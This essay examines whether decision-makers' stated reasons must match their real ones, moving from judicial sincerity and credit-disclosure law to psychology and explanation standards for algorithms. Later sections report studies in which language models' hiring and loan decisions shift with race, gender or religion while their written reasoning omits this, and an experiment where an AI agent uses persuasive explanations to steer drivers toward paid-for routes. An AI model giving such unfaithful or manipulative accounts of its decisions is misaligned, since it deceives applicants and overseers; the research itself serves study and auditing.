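Legal scholars were arguing about this long before people worried about algorithms. Martin Golding wrote that if a judge didn't sincerely hold the reasons he gave, that would be unfortunate but irrelevant to whether the decision was justifiable, which depends on how well it is reasoned. Babic and colleagues say something similar about appeals. Schwartzman (2008) answers Golding in *Judicial Sincerity*.

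Schwartzman separates sincerity from candour. People are sincere if they mean to say what they say and believe it. Candour can mean disclosing enough not to mislead anyone knowingly, or disclosing everything relevant. In a story he retells, St Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors rowed towards him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. He said nothing false, so he was sincere, but he wasn't candid in either sense. The lender could do the same to Ben by writing only that he would have got the loan with a debt of 4, which is true.

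Under Schwartzman's principle, a court's decision is legitimate only if the judge meets three conditions:

- she believes that her reason is sufficient to justify the decision;
- she makes the reason known to the people the decision governs;
- she asserts only reasons that she believes are sufficient.

His argument starts from the fact that courts use force, often on people who had no choice about being there. Judges therefore owe these people reasons that they can, at least in principle, understand and accept. Judges also make mistakes, so nobody can be confident that a reason is good enough until others have had a chance to criticise it. Litigants do seem to want reasons. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeal judge in Washington, D.C., reported that her court promised a prompt decision to parties willing to do without a written opinion, and that no one had accepted the offer in her nearly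 five years there.

Schwartzman replies to Golding that judges are more likely to give good reasons if they believe them, and that insincere reasons prevent the public from examining the actual grounds of a decision. The first reply doesn't help Ben much, because he can judge whether debt is a good reason to refuse a loan without knowing what anyone at the lender believes. The second is more important, because even if Ben won the argument about debt, the lender would go on deducting 6 points from his neighbours.

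But this second reply supports a stronger principle than the one Schwartzman defends. A judge might rule against a defendant because she dislikes him, while sincerely believing that contract law requires the same result. She can meet all three conditions even though the reason she gives didn't produce the decision. Schwartzman also accepts that people who are wrong about their own beliefs can still be sincere. His principle is therefore about what judges believe, and a sincere explanation may not give the reasons that produced the decision.

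The gap is wider for an opaque model, which could have learned the postcode deduction from past loans without anyone putting it there. The clerk who writes to Ben may never have heard of the deduction. She may sincerely believe that his debt was too high, but her letter will mislead him as badly as a deliberate lie. But if the managers know the rule, the letter is insincere by Schwartzman's standard. They lend to other people with the same income and debt, so they can't believe that his debt is a sufficient reason to refuse a loan.

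The principle doesn't require judges to disclose everything. Schwartzman imagines three appeal judges who agree on the result of a case. One of them thinks that either of two reasons would be enough and prefers the more ambitious one, but his colleagues reject it. He may base the opinion on the other reason and leave out the one he prefers, because he has still given the parties a reason that he believes is sufficient. Full disclosure might only encourage judges to insult one another in print. On this view, a lender with two sufficient reasons to refuse somebody could give just one. The letter to Ben is different because it leaves out the postcode, and the lender would have approved him if it had ignored the postcode.

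Some critics think even this principle asks too much. They argue that judges sometimes have to hide their disagreements to protect the court's authority, and often cite the unanimous ruling against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). Schwartzman replies that southern states resisted the ruling on a massive scale anyway, and that a bitterly divided Supreme Court kept broad public support after it settled the 2000 presidential election. Neither example proves much, since nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Schwartzman does accept that judges may face a real conflict when the law is deeply immoral and they could protect someone by lying about what it requires.

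Other legal scholars also disagree about how strict the duty is. Cohen (2010), in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving*, treats it as an open question when legal decision-makers may lie. Fallon, in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, distinguishes ideals of candour, which even the best judges don't fully meet, from minimal obligations, which judges are highly culpable for breaching. The minimal obligations are to believe one's arguments and conclusions, not to mislead, and to be conscientious about making one's reasoning intelligible. The obligation not to mislead would apply to Ben's letter even if every word in it were true.

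Several of these writers see reasons as a limit on power. *Reason-giving in Court Practice* (2012), which draws on interviews with French judges, describes reasons as a check on discretion. Krotoszynski (2022), in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, argues that American constitutional doctrines effectively constrain judges when the doctrines reflect sincere reasons. Stated reasons can't limit power if they play no part in the decision. If the lender may write "debt" whatever its rule contains, having to write a letter doesn't restrain it.

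### Citizens with hidden motives

Political philosophers have a similar dispute about public reason, a standard that many of them extend to ordinary citizens who support coercive laws. Robert Audi proposed two principles. People who advocate such a law should have an adequate secular reason for it and be willing to offer that reason. They should also have enough secular motivation that they would support the law even if they had no religious reason to.

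Suppose a woman campaigns for shops to close on Sundays. She argues that shop workers need the same day off as their families, and she believes this is reason enough. But her motive is her faith, and she would campaign just as hard if the workers didn't mind working Sundays. She satisfies Audi's first principle and violates his second.

Some public-reason theorists would keep the first principle, at least in some form, and drop the second. They argue that whether a law is justified depends on the reasons for and against it, not on what goes on in its supporters' minds. People also find it hard to tell which of their reasons really moves them, so they may be unable to follow the second principle. Schwartzman takes a position in between. According to *Two papers on Public Reason* (2010), he later defended sincere public justification against the objection that public reason permits, and perhaps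 encourages, insincerity. Carey, in *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity*, would replace the demand for sincerity with one for honesty.

The case against judging motives is quite persuasive for laws. A Sunday closing law shuts the same shops whatever its supporters' motives, and anybody can read it. But this doesn't excuse the lender, because the deduction it hides from Ben is part of the rule and changes who gets a loan. If the lender had applied the debt limit it applies to everybody else, Ben would have the money.

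### Late reasons and contrived reasons

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's order on a ground that the agency hadn't relied on when it made its decision. Managers of a utility company had bought some of its shares while it was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission relied on earlier court rulings about people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the order. The Commission's lawyers then argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the order, but the Commission hadn't based its decision on that experience.

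The Court left a different rule in place for judges, under which an appeal court may uphold a correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason for it. This goes further in Babic and colleagues' direction than their own example, because the appeal court can supply a reason that nobody had given. But it can do so because it can answer the legal question itself. Congress had left the choice of policy to the Commission, and a court couldn't make that choice for it. A lender deciding how much risk to accept is more like the Commission than a trial judge in this respect.

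Chenery's protection is limited. The Commission reconsidered the case, issued essentially the same order with new reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. And because the rule bars only reasons given too late, an official who writes down a false reason at the time of the decision complies with it.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a false reason in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested it to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court found that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question, but it sent the decision back to his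 department because the official reason seemed contrived. The government then dropped the question.

So the Court refused to let a policy go ahead on a false reason, even though it thought a reasonable official could have chosen the policy. That makes sense only if something besides the quality of the available reasons matters. But the judges also said that courts should not normally look into the motives of senior officials, and that a decision isn't invalid merely because an official had further, unstated reasons. The record of how Ross had acted was unusually damaging. The Court treated a contrived reason somewhat as Babic and colleagues treat a bribe, as an exception that needs strong evidence.

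### What lenders have to disclose

These two rulings apply to federal agencies, not private lenders. Lenders in the United States come under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "You didn't reach our minimum score" isn't specific enough. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

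The commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. One method it describes compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the minimum. Suppose those people lose an average of 2.5 points to debt and none to their postcode. Ben loses 6.4 points to debt and 6 to his postcode, so he does worse than they do by 3.9 points on debt and 6 on postcode. Postcode therefore ranks first among his reasons, and a letter that mentions only debt breaks the rule.

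Ben's lender could comply by adding one word, "postcode", because the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. Credit law therefore requires roughly the opposite of what Babic and colleagues recommend, since Ben would learn what produced his refusal but not why anyone thought it right. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, said in guidance that lenders have the same duty when they use complex algorithms. An agency can withdraw guidance fairly easily, but this duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

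European data protection law requires something broader. Under the ruling in CK's case, she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Metikoš (2025) notes in *A Procedural Sedative* that the Court wants such explanations to enable people to contest decisions. The right covers only automated decisions, but in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court extended these rules to some preparatory decisions. A lender therefore can't always avoid the rules by having a clerk approve a score that another company calculated.

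Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The right applies even if a person made the decision with the system's help. As quoted by Douglas, it is a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the American credit commentary and the ruling in CK's case, this wording doesn't include "actually", but an explanation that left out a decisive factor would hardly be clear or meaningful.

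Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, so the postponement may not formally cover it. But Article 86 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and people may find it hard to rely on before the rules for those systems take effect.

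The table compares these rules by supposing that Ben's lender had to follow each of them in turn.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What the stated reasons must match | Does Ben's letter comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chenery* | US federal agencies | The grounds the agency relied on when it decided | Yes, if debt was the only reason on record |
| The census ruling | US federal agencies | The agency's genuine reason, at least where there is strong evidence of pretence | No, if such evidence came out |
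| Regulation B | Lenders in the US | The factors the lender actually considered or scored | No, because it omits the postcode |
| The ruling in CK's case | Organisations that make automated decisions under EU data protection law | The procedure and principles they actually applied to the person's data | No, because it hides the deduction |
| Article 86 | Organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems in the EU | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Probably not, because the postcode was decisive |

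All of these rules are about the decision-maker's own reasons, and none lets the decision-maker substitute better ones thought of afterwards. They still allow a good deal of simplification. American lenders can leave out how each factor counted, and European lenders don't have to supply a formula that the applicant couldn't follow. But neither may name one factor when another made the difference. Only the census ruling is about why somebody adopted a policy, and it is the one that courts apply most reluctantly.

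### Why Ben can't check the letter

A duty to give the real reasons doesn't help Ben much if he can't find out that the lender has broken it. Ana could tell that something was wrong because the lender refused her a second time after she relied on a faulty formula. But if Ben pays off 4 thousand and applies again, he will get the loan, and the letter will seem to have been right.

Metikoš thinks the ruling in CK's case makes such letters too easy to send. The organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation, and it has an interest in calming people and avoiding blame. Since the Court excluded technical details that a layperson couldn't understand, outsiders may have almost no way to test the explanation. If the organisation objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or a data protection authority has to weigh the competing interests. Metikoš expects organisations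 to use this step to delay, because these institutions are already overloaded.

He concludes that Europeans have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This seems too harsh a reading of the ruling, because an account of the procedure "actually applied" has to be true, but it may well be correct about what people can enforce. CK's refusal at least conflicted with the firm's own information about her, whereas "Your debt was too high" fits Ben's refusal perfectly.

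Metikoš would like courts to read Article 86 as a requirement to use interpretable models and to give critical outsiders as much access as possible. Access is probably more important for Ben, since the rule a lender publishes may not be the one it uses. But even an inspector with full access would first have to suspect the postcode, and nothing in Ben's letter would give her a reason to suspect it.

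## Reasons reported by people and by language models

The clerk who wrote to Ben could mislead him without knowing it, because she had never heard of the postcode deduction. But she might have misled him even if she had made the decision herself. People simplify when they explain their own decisions, and psychologists have found that they also sincerely give false reasons. Some philosophers conclude that we shouldn't demand more of machines than of people. Language models complicate the comparison, because they can both decide on an application and write reasons for it.

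### What people can report about their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everybody denied that it had mattered.

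They also described an experiment in which students read a job applicant's file and rated her. The researchers varied details such as her grades and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The students' reports of what had influenced their ratings bore little relation to what actually had, except when they rated her intelligence. Their reports resembled the guesses of people who had never read the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from common ideas about what would influence anybody.

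In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

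Later researchers have challenged both results. Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have worked along the row, preferring each new pair unless it seemed worse. Such a shopper would tend to choose a pair on the right without considering position, so she could truthfully deny that position was her reason. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with interviewers who first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. These participants noticed about 80% of the switches.

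So people can report their reasons better than the original experiments suggest, if they have skilled help. A loan officer rarely gets that help, but she has written rules and figures to refer to, which the shoppers didn't have. The experiments show that a sincere and fluent reason can be false, but not how often this happens in lending.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three co-authors use evidence about human decisions to argue against a double standard that demands too much of algorithms. They think people hold this standard partly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge can state which considerations counted, but she can't observe how her brain weighed them. Even after months of thought, people usually explain a decision in a few sentences about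 the factor that seemed most important.

Zerilli and his co-authors would accept the same kind of explanation from an algorithm. A driver might learn which facts raised her predicted risk of an accident, or that driving less at night would have got her cheaper insurance. They think the standard of explanation should rise with the stakes, whether a person or an algorithm decides. They object to a 2018 proposal by a House of Lords committee to bar AI systems from decisions that substantially affect people's lives unless the systems could generate full explanations of their decisions. They think this would block the technology in areas such as medicine, where it might do the most good.

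On this view, an explanation of an algorithm doesn't need to be more faithful than the reasons people normally give. But putting up with poor explanations from people doesn't show that such explanations are good enough. We may tolerate them only because nobody knows how to get better ones.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, mentions the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who would hold machines to a higher standard than people. Two kinds of situation support their position.

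In the first case, the fault lies in the design. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed and killed 189 people after its automatic stability system repeatedly pushed the nose down. We could explain this by saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high. That describes its behaviour fairly, but it leaves out the design flaw. The system relied on a single sensor, and that sensor was faulty.

In the second, no everyday description fits. A program that recognises dogs in photographs might depend on a quantity like this one, where each x is the colour value of a pixel:

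x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³

People have no word for this quantity. An explanation that mentioned ears and tails would be easy to read, but nobody could be sure it matched what the program did. In both situations, the explanation has to be true of the design as well as the pattern of decisions. This is a reasonable demand because engineers can inspect and rebuild a program, which nobody can do to a judge.

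Such explanations are mainly useful to engineers and inspectors. The formula for dogs, however faithful, would not help someone whose passport photograph the program had rejected.

Some philosophers instead defend equal standards on the grounds that people need explanations to make their own plans. If an overworked doctor rings a patient and tells him he needs heart surgery without giving reasons, the patient is no better off than if a computer had made the recommendation. On this view, he has a claim to an explanation if it matters for something important in his life and somebody can give it. There is always such a person for automated decisions, because people chose the system and decided to rely on it.

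The explanation has to meet the same standard whether a doctor or a program made the recommendation. The patient must be able to use it to make decisions, and it must be true wherever it affects his plans. He couldn't use a printout of the program's calculations, and a comforting falsehood would have him deciding on the basis of something untrue.

It would be odd to refuse to check a machine, for example by rerunning it with one entry changed, just because nobody can do the same check on a person. People can be equally entitled to the truth even when it is easier to find out in one case than in the other.

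### Describing a machine as if it had beliefs

The idea of saying what a stability system "believed" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We could predict a chess computer's moves by calculating how electrons flow through its circuits (the physical stance) or by working through its program (the design stance). It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and then work out which moves would be sensible (the intentional stance). We treat the computer as a rational agent because doing so predicts its moves, without claiming that any part inside it is a belief or a wish.

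Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), argues that explanations of this kind are often enough for judging an automated decision.

1. To judge a decision, people need a brief account of the considerations behind it.
2. They also need some assurance that those considerations were really at work, and they get it if the account correctly predicts what the system does with other inputs.
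3. An account in terms of beliefs and aims can be brief and predict well.
4. So such an account is often enough, even if nothing inside the system resembles the beliefs it describes.

Suppose a network rates prisoners who apply for parole, and we attribute to it the belief that people over 21 whose offences score above 8 out of 10 are high-risk. We can then predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 as low-risk. A prisoner's lawyer could dispute the belief without examining the network. Someone who knows about sentencing still has to judge whether the belief is reasonable, so Zerilli doesn't claim that the explanation makes the rating right.

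Zerilli therefore allows an explanation to be "highly idealized" as long as it reliably tracks what the system does. This resembles the defence of false models in science, but he adds a definite test. The explanation must predict the system's decisions much better than chance and at least as well as human reasons predict human decisions. The second requirement may be very weak, as the experiments with stockings and photographs suggest, and Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithful human reasons are.

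An explanation can also predict most decisions correctly while omitting the one fact that matters. Suppose 5% of applicants live in Ben's postcode, and an explanation describes the lender's rule perfectly except that it leaves out the deduction. It will predict at least 95% of the decisions correctly, and Zerilli's test will reveal the omission only if someone varies the postcode.

Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation. One of his examples is a system that found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. The likely reason is that doctors treated these patients more aggressively. "The system believes that asthma lowers the risk" would accurately report what it had learned, but a hospital that acted on it might withhold the treatment that kept those patients alive. He also accepts that engineers need to know a system's design when it malfunctions,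 so he could agree with much of the case for looking inside the aircraft's software.

### Taylor's turn to outcomes

Taylor objects to asking automated systems for reasons at all. She accepts that we can often explain an event by naming something that made a difference to it, but points out that people may need to know more. Suppose a mortgage applicant learns that her short borrowing history made the difference. The lender may care about borrowing history because it shows how responsibly someone handles credit, or only because people with long histories tend to be richer. The second reason is arguably less fair, so the applicant wants to know why that factor counts.

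According to Taylor, asking for the reasons behind a decision treats its source as a rational being like ourselves. She compares asking software for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. The software may reflect a company's reasons, but companies often keep those secret.

Zerilli can answer the comparison with clouds because he attributes beliefs to machines only where this helps people predict what they will do, and treating clouds as rational doesn't help anyone predict the weather. He doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs. But the mortgage applicant needs more than predictions. Even if she could predict every refusal from people's borrowing histories, she wouldn't know why a lender should care about those histories. Only the lender can answer that, so Taylor's example seems to support questioning the lender more than giving up on reasons. The law can also require a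 company to disclose its reasons, although it can't give software reasons that the software doesn't have.

Taylor would instead judge automated decisions by their results. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on anyone's state of mind. If a system consistently favours the rich, people have grounds to object without knowing how it works. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well this approach would protect fairness or help people run their own lives. It would do little for a loan applicant whose debt a clerk had mistyped, since the lender's overall results could still look fair.

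Results are still useful for testing stated reasons. Researchers can give a system two applications that differ in one respect, compare the decisions, and see whether the stated reasons include that difference.

### Hiring decisions and the reasons models gave

Zerilli argued in 2022 that we can safely assume good faith in machine-learning systems because they are too simple to have deceptive motives. He was writing about networks that classify cases or assign scores, whose explanations come from people or from separate methods. A language model generates its own stated reasons, as text, just as it generates its answer. Training can make it good at producing plausible reasons without making it good at reporting what affected its answer, so its reasons can mislead people even if the model has nothing like a motive to deceive.

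Karvonen and Marks (June 2025) tested language models on screening job applicants in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave the models résumés from people in information technology and varied signals of race and gender, such as the candidate's name. Each model had to decide whether to interview the candidate, and every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

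In a simple version of the task, these instructions almost eliminated the differences between groups. The differences returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever such differences appeared, the models favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

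In some tests, the models wrote out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for relevant words and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender as a justification. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed when the signal of race or gender changed, but they found no acknowledgement of this in the reasoning.

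Removing names from the résumés didn't solve the problem. When the researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, several models favoured people from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over people from Georgetown or Emory. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers neutralised the patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race. They had identified those patterns from a separate set of examples, so the smaller difference is good evidence that race was part of the cause.

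The experiment was simpler than real hiring. Its prompts usually had no detailed job description, and it compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. It can't show how often employers' systems behave like this, but it shows that someone checking the stated reasons can find nothing wrong even when the decisions differ greatly between groups.

### One sentence about religion

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance which factors to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that also looks for factors nobody had thought of.

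1. A language model reads a small sample of applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of an application, one that makes the factor more prominent and one that plays it down or removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The researchers count how often the factor turns a refusal into an approval, and how often it does the opposite. If it has no effect, the two counts should be about equal.
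5. They report a hidden influence if the counts differ by more than chance would explain, and the model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, decided on 2,500 invented loan applications. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Two of the applications had identical finances and differed only by a sentence about religion. The model rejected one on the stated ground that the debt was too high for the income, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same level of debt.

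A difference of 3.7 points across 2,500 applications is about 93 more approvals. Suppose 220 applicants were approved only in the version with the minority religion, and 127 only in the other version. Some of these decisions might have changed anyway because models can be inconsistent, but inconsistency alone should produce about as many changes in each direction. The surplus of 93 shows that religion mattered overall, but even the researchers couldn't be sure that religion decided any particular case.

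In the hiring task, the hidden influences changed interview rates by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Most concerned gender or race, but one model, QwQ-32B, favoured candidates who spoke better Spanish, which might be sensible for some jobs. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair, and leave it to people to decide whether a factor should count.

The results call for some caution, partly because another language model, which can make mistakes, judged whether the stated reasons cited a factor. For about a third of the hidden influences, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The tested models also openly cited many of the factors that affected them. All seven models date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to the models that lenders and employers use now.

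### What an applicant can infer from a stated reason

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans and sends a refused applicant the model's explanation, "Your debt is too high for your income." This may be a good normative reason for refusing her and still be false as a report of why she was refused, if the model would have approved someone of another religion with the same debt and income.

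She can't infer much from the fact that the letter doesn't mention religion. Suppose she thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that religion had made the difference. If it had, going by the loan experiment, the model would have left it out about 87.6% of the time. If it hadn't, assume that the model would always have left it out. After reading the letter, she should put the chance at:

(0.1 × 0.876) ÷ (0.1 × 0.876 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.089

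The letter has lowered her estimate from 10% to 8.9%. If the model behaved as Claude 4 Sonnet did with the 63 résumés, she would have no reason to lower it. A letter that mentioned religion would be much more informative, because she could ask the lender why.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning may be a better guide to how it reached an answer when it needs several steps to solve the problem. Screening a résumé doesn't require several steps, so the model can easily produce reasons that had little to do with its decision. By the same logic, an applicant might reasonably trust a model's calculation of her debt as a share of her income more than its claim that this share was decisive.

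A loan officer's stated reason could be just as false, but it may affect what she does next. Some philosophers point out that people who give a reason often try to live up to it afterwards. If the officer tells one applicant that his debt was too high, she may feel bound to refuse the next person with the same debt, and the reason would then be true of that second decision even if it was false of the first. Similarly, in later work on photographs, Johansson and colleagues found that people tricked into defending a face they had rejected became more likely to choose it afterwards.

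A language model that handles each application separately doesn't carry its reasons from one to the next in this way. In the experiment with religion, the same level of debt was unacceptable in one of its responses and acceptable in another. The lender can provide consistency by setting a limit on debt and applying it to everybody. An inspector could then check the limit against the lender's records, and the applicant could hold the lender to a reason it had adopted.

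## What people accept and what they have reason to accept

Most refused applicants will never have an inspector check the lender's records for them. They read the letter and either put up with it or complain. If they put up with it, they accept the explanation. The explanation is acceptable if they have good reason to accept it. Researchers can measure acceptance by questioning people or watching what they do, but this can't settle whether an explanation is acceptable.

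Suppose a woman who earns 38 thousand and owes 12 thousand applies to Ben's lender. She lives outside the postcode that lowers Ben's score by 6 points, so she scores 23.6, and the lender writes to her, "Your debt was too high." Ben received the same letter, but he owes only 8 thousand and would have got the loan if he had lived elsewhere. If researchers asked a thousand people how satisfied they would be with this letter, the answers couldn't show that the woman has good reason to accept it and Ben doesn't, because the wording is identical in both cases.

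People can also reject what they have good reason to accept. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that a process may be fair by some objective standard and still seem unfair to the people it affects. People tend to judge a process more kindly when the result favours them. A person can also accept an explanation without accepting the decision. Ana could agree that the lender has described its rule honestly and still think the rule too harsh.

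Writers on this subject don't always separate acceptance from acceptability. Tajouri and colleagues argue that automated decisions are acceptable only if their recipients see them as justified, which is closer to acceptance. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) call a policy legitimate when people have good reason to support it, which is closer to acceptability.

### The photocopier

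The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons comes from a university library in New York. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to pay for photocopies and asked to use the machine first to copy 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only this request, while others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). A request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

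| Request | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with an empty reason | Agreed with a real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 people | 94% of 16 people |
| Big | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 people | 42% of 24 people |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small requests but had no effect on big ones. Langer and her co-authors concluded that people grant small favours by habit if they hear anything that sounds like a reason, but think about the reason when a favour takes some effort.

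Popular accounts often leave out the bottom row. Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), also shows that the evidence in the top row is weak. The gap between 60% and 93% comes from five people, and its standard error is 14 percentage points. With small and big requests combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty one and 62.5% when given a real one. Folkes ran similar experiments for *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), and two of them failed to reproduce the original result. In another, people were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they must have been listening to the reasons. Gelman points out that Folkes changed the wording, so these weren't exact replications. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not,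 a much weaker claim than the one their experiment is famous for.

Even if we take the experiment at face value, a lender has little reason to hope that letters that give no real reason will calm people, because a refused loan is more like the big request than the small one. The people who gave way over a few pages may also have had good reason to, since it barely inconvenienced them, and most people agreed to small requests without hearing any reason.

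### Empty explanations of algorithms

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same comparison with a phone app that recommends meals. "Placebic" is Langer's word for information that works like a placebo. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother dislikes salad. Ten people received no explanations, ten received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten read how the app used the mother's age, weight and height to choose her meals, and how certain its recommendations were.

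| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With groups this small, the results are only a hint. They are more troubling, though, because the app was a mock-up that calculated nothing. The fuller explanations described an algorithm that didn't exist, and all ten people who read them said they trusted it.

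A larger experiment shows what such ratings can miss. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers afterwards. A third saw only these answers. Another third also read an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The rest also read a useful one, for example that this person would live a long time and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then worked through ten more cases without help, for a bonus.

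People who read useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who read empty ones and 2.87 for those who read none. The difference between useful and empty explanations is statistically significant. The difference between useful explanations and none isn't quite, although people who read useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than those who read none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty.

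The empty explanations in this experiment were much like bare justifications, because they asserted that an age was the best one without saying why. The useful explanations described how a fact about the person affected the answer, and only these helped people. This result counts against letters like "We don't believe that a loan is right for you at this time," which Ana might be quite satisfied with but learn nothing from. It doesn't count against Kolářová and Schmude, who want people to receive justifications as well as descriptions, because a proper justification would include reasons.

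Other experiments suggest that people are harder to fool. Papenmeier and colleagues, in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), found that neither faithful nor random explanations raised people's reported trust. Explanations lowered trust in the best system, and people distrusted a very bad one whatever the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and those who received bogus explanations were less inclined to follow the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The source may also matter. Shymanski and her co-authors mention an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations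 increased trust only if people thought a human had given them.

So empty explanations don't reliably win people's trust. But this does little to protect Ben, because his letter names a specific, relevant factor that did lower his score, and reading it carefully would give him no further reason to doubt it.

### Explanations that follow good practice

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, used research on what people like in an explanation to mislead participants. According to that research, people prefer explanations that are selective, compare options, avoid probabilities and sound conversational. Fifty people looked at maps showing several routes and their journey times, and chose a route. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and they chose again. The imagined motive for the recommendation was that a shopkeeper had paid for more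 drivers to pass the shop.

| Agent | How it explained its recommendation | How often people switched | Who would install it in their car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | With a long, true and unhelpful discussion of traffic, distance and so on | Over 43% of the time | 40% |
| Contrastive | By comparing the route only with slower ones | Over 43% of the time | 38% |
| Statistical | With general formulas for journey times | 15% of the time | 6% |
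| Sociable | By flattering the driver's good taste | 18% of the time | 4% |

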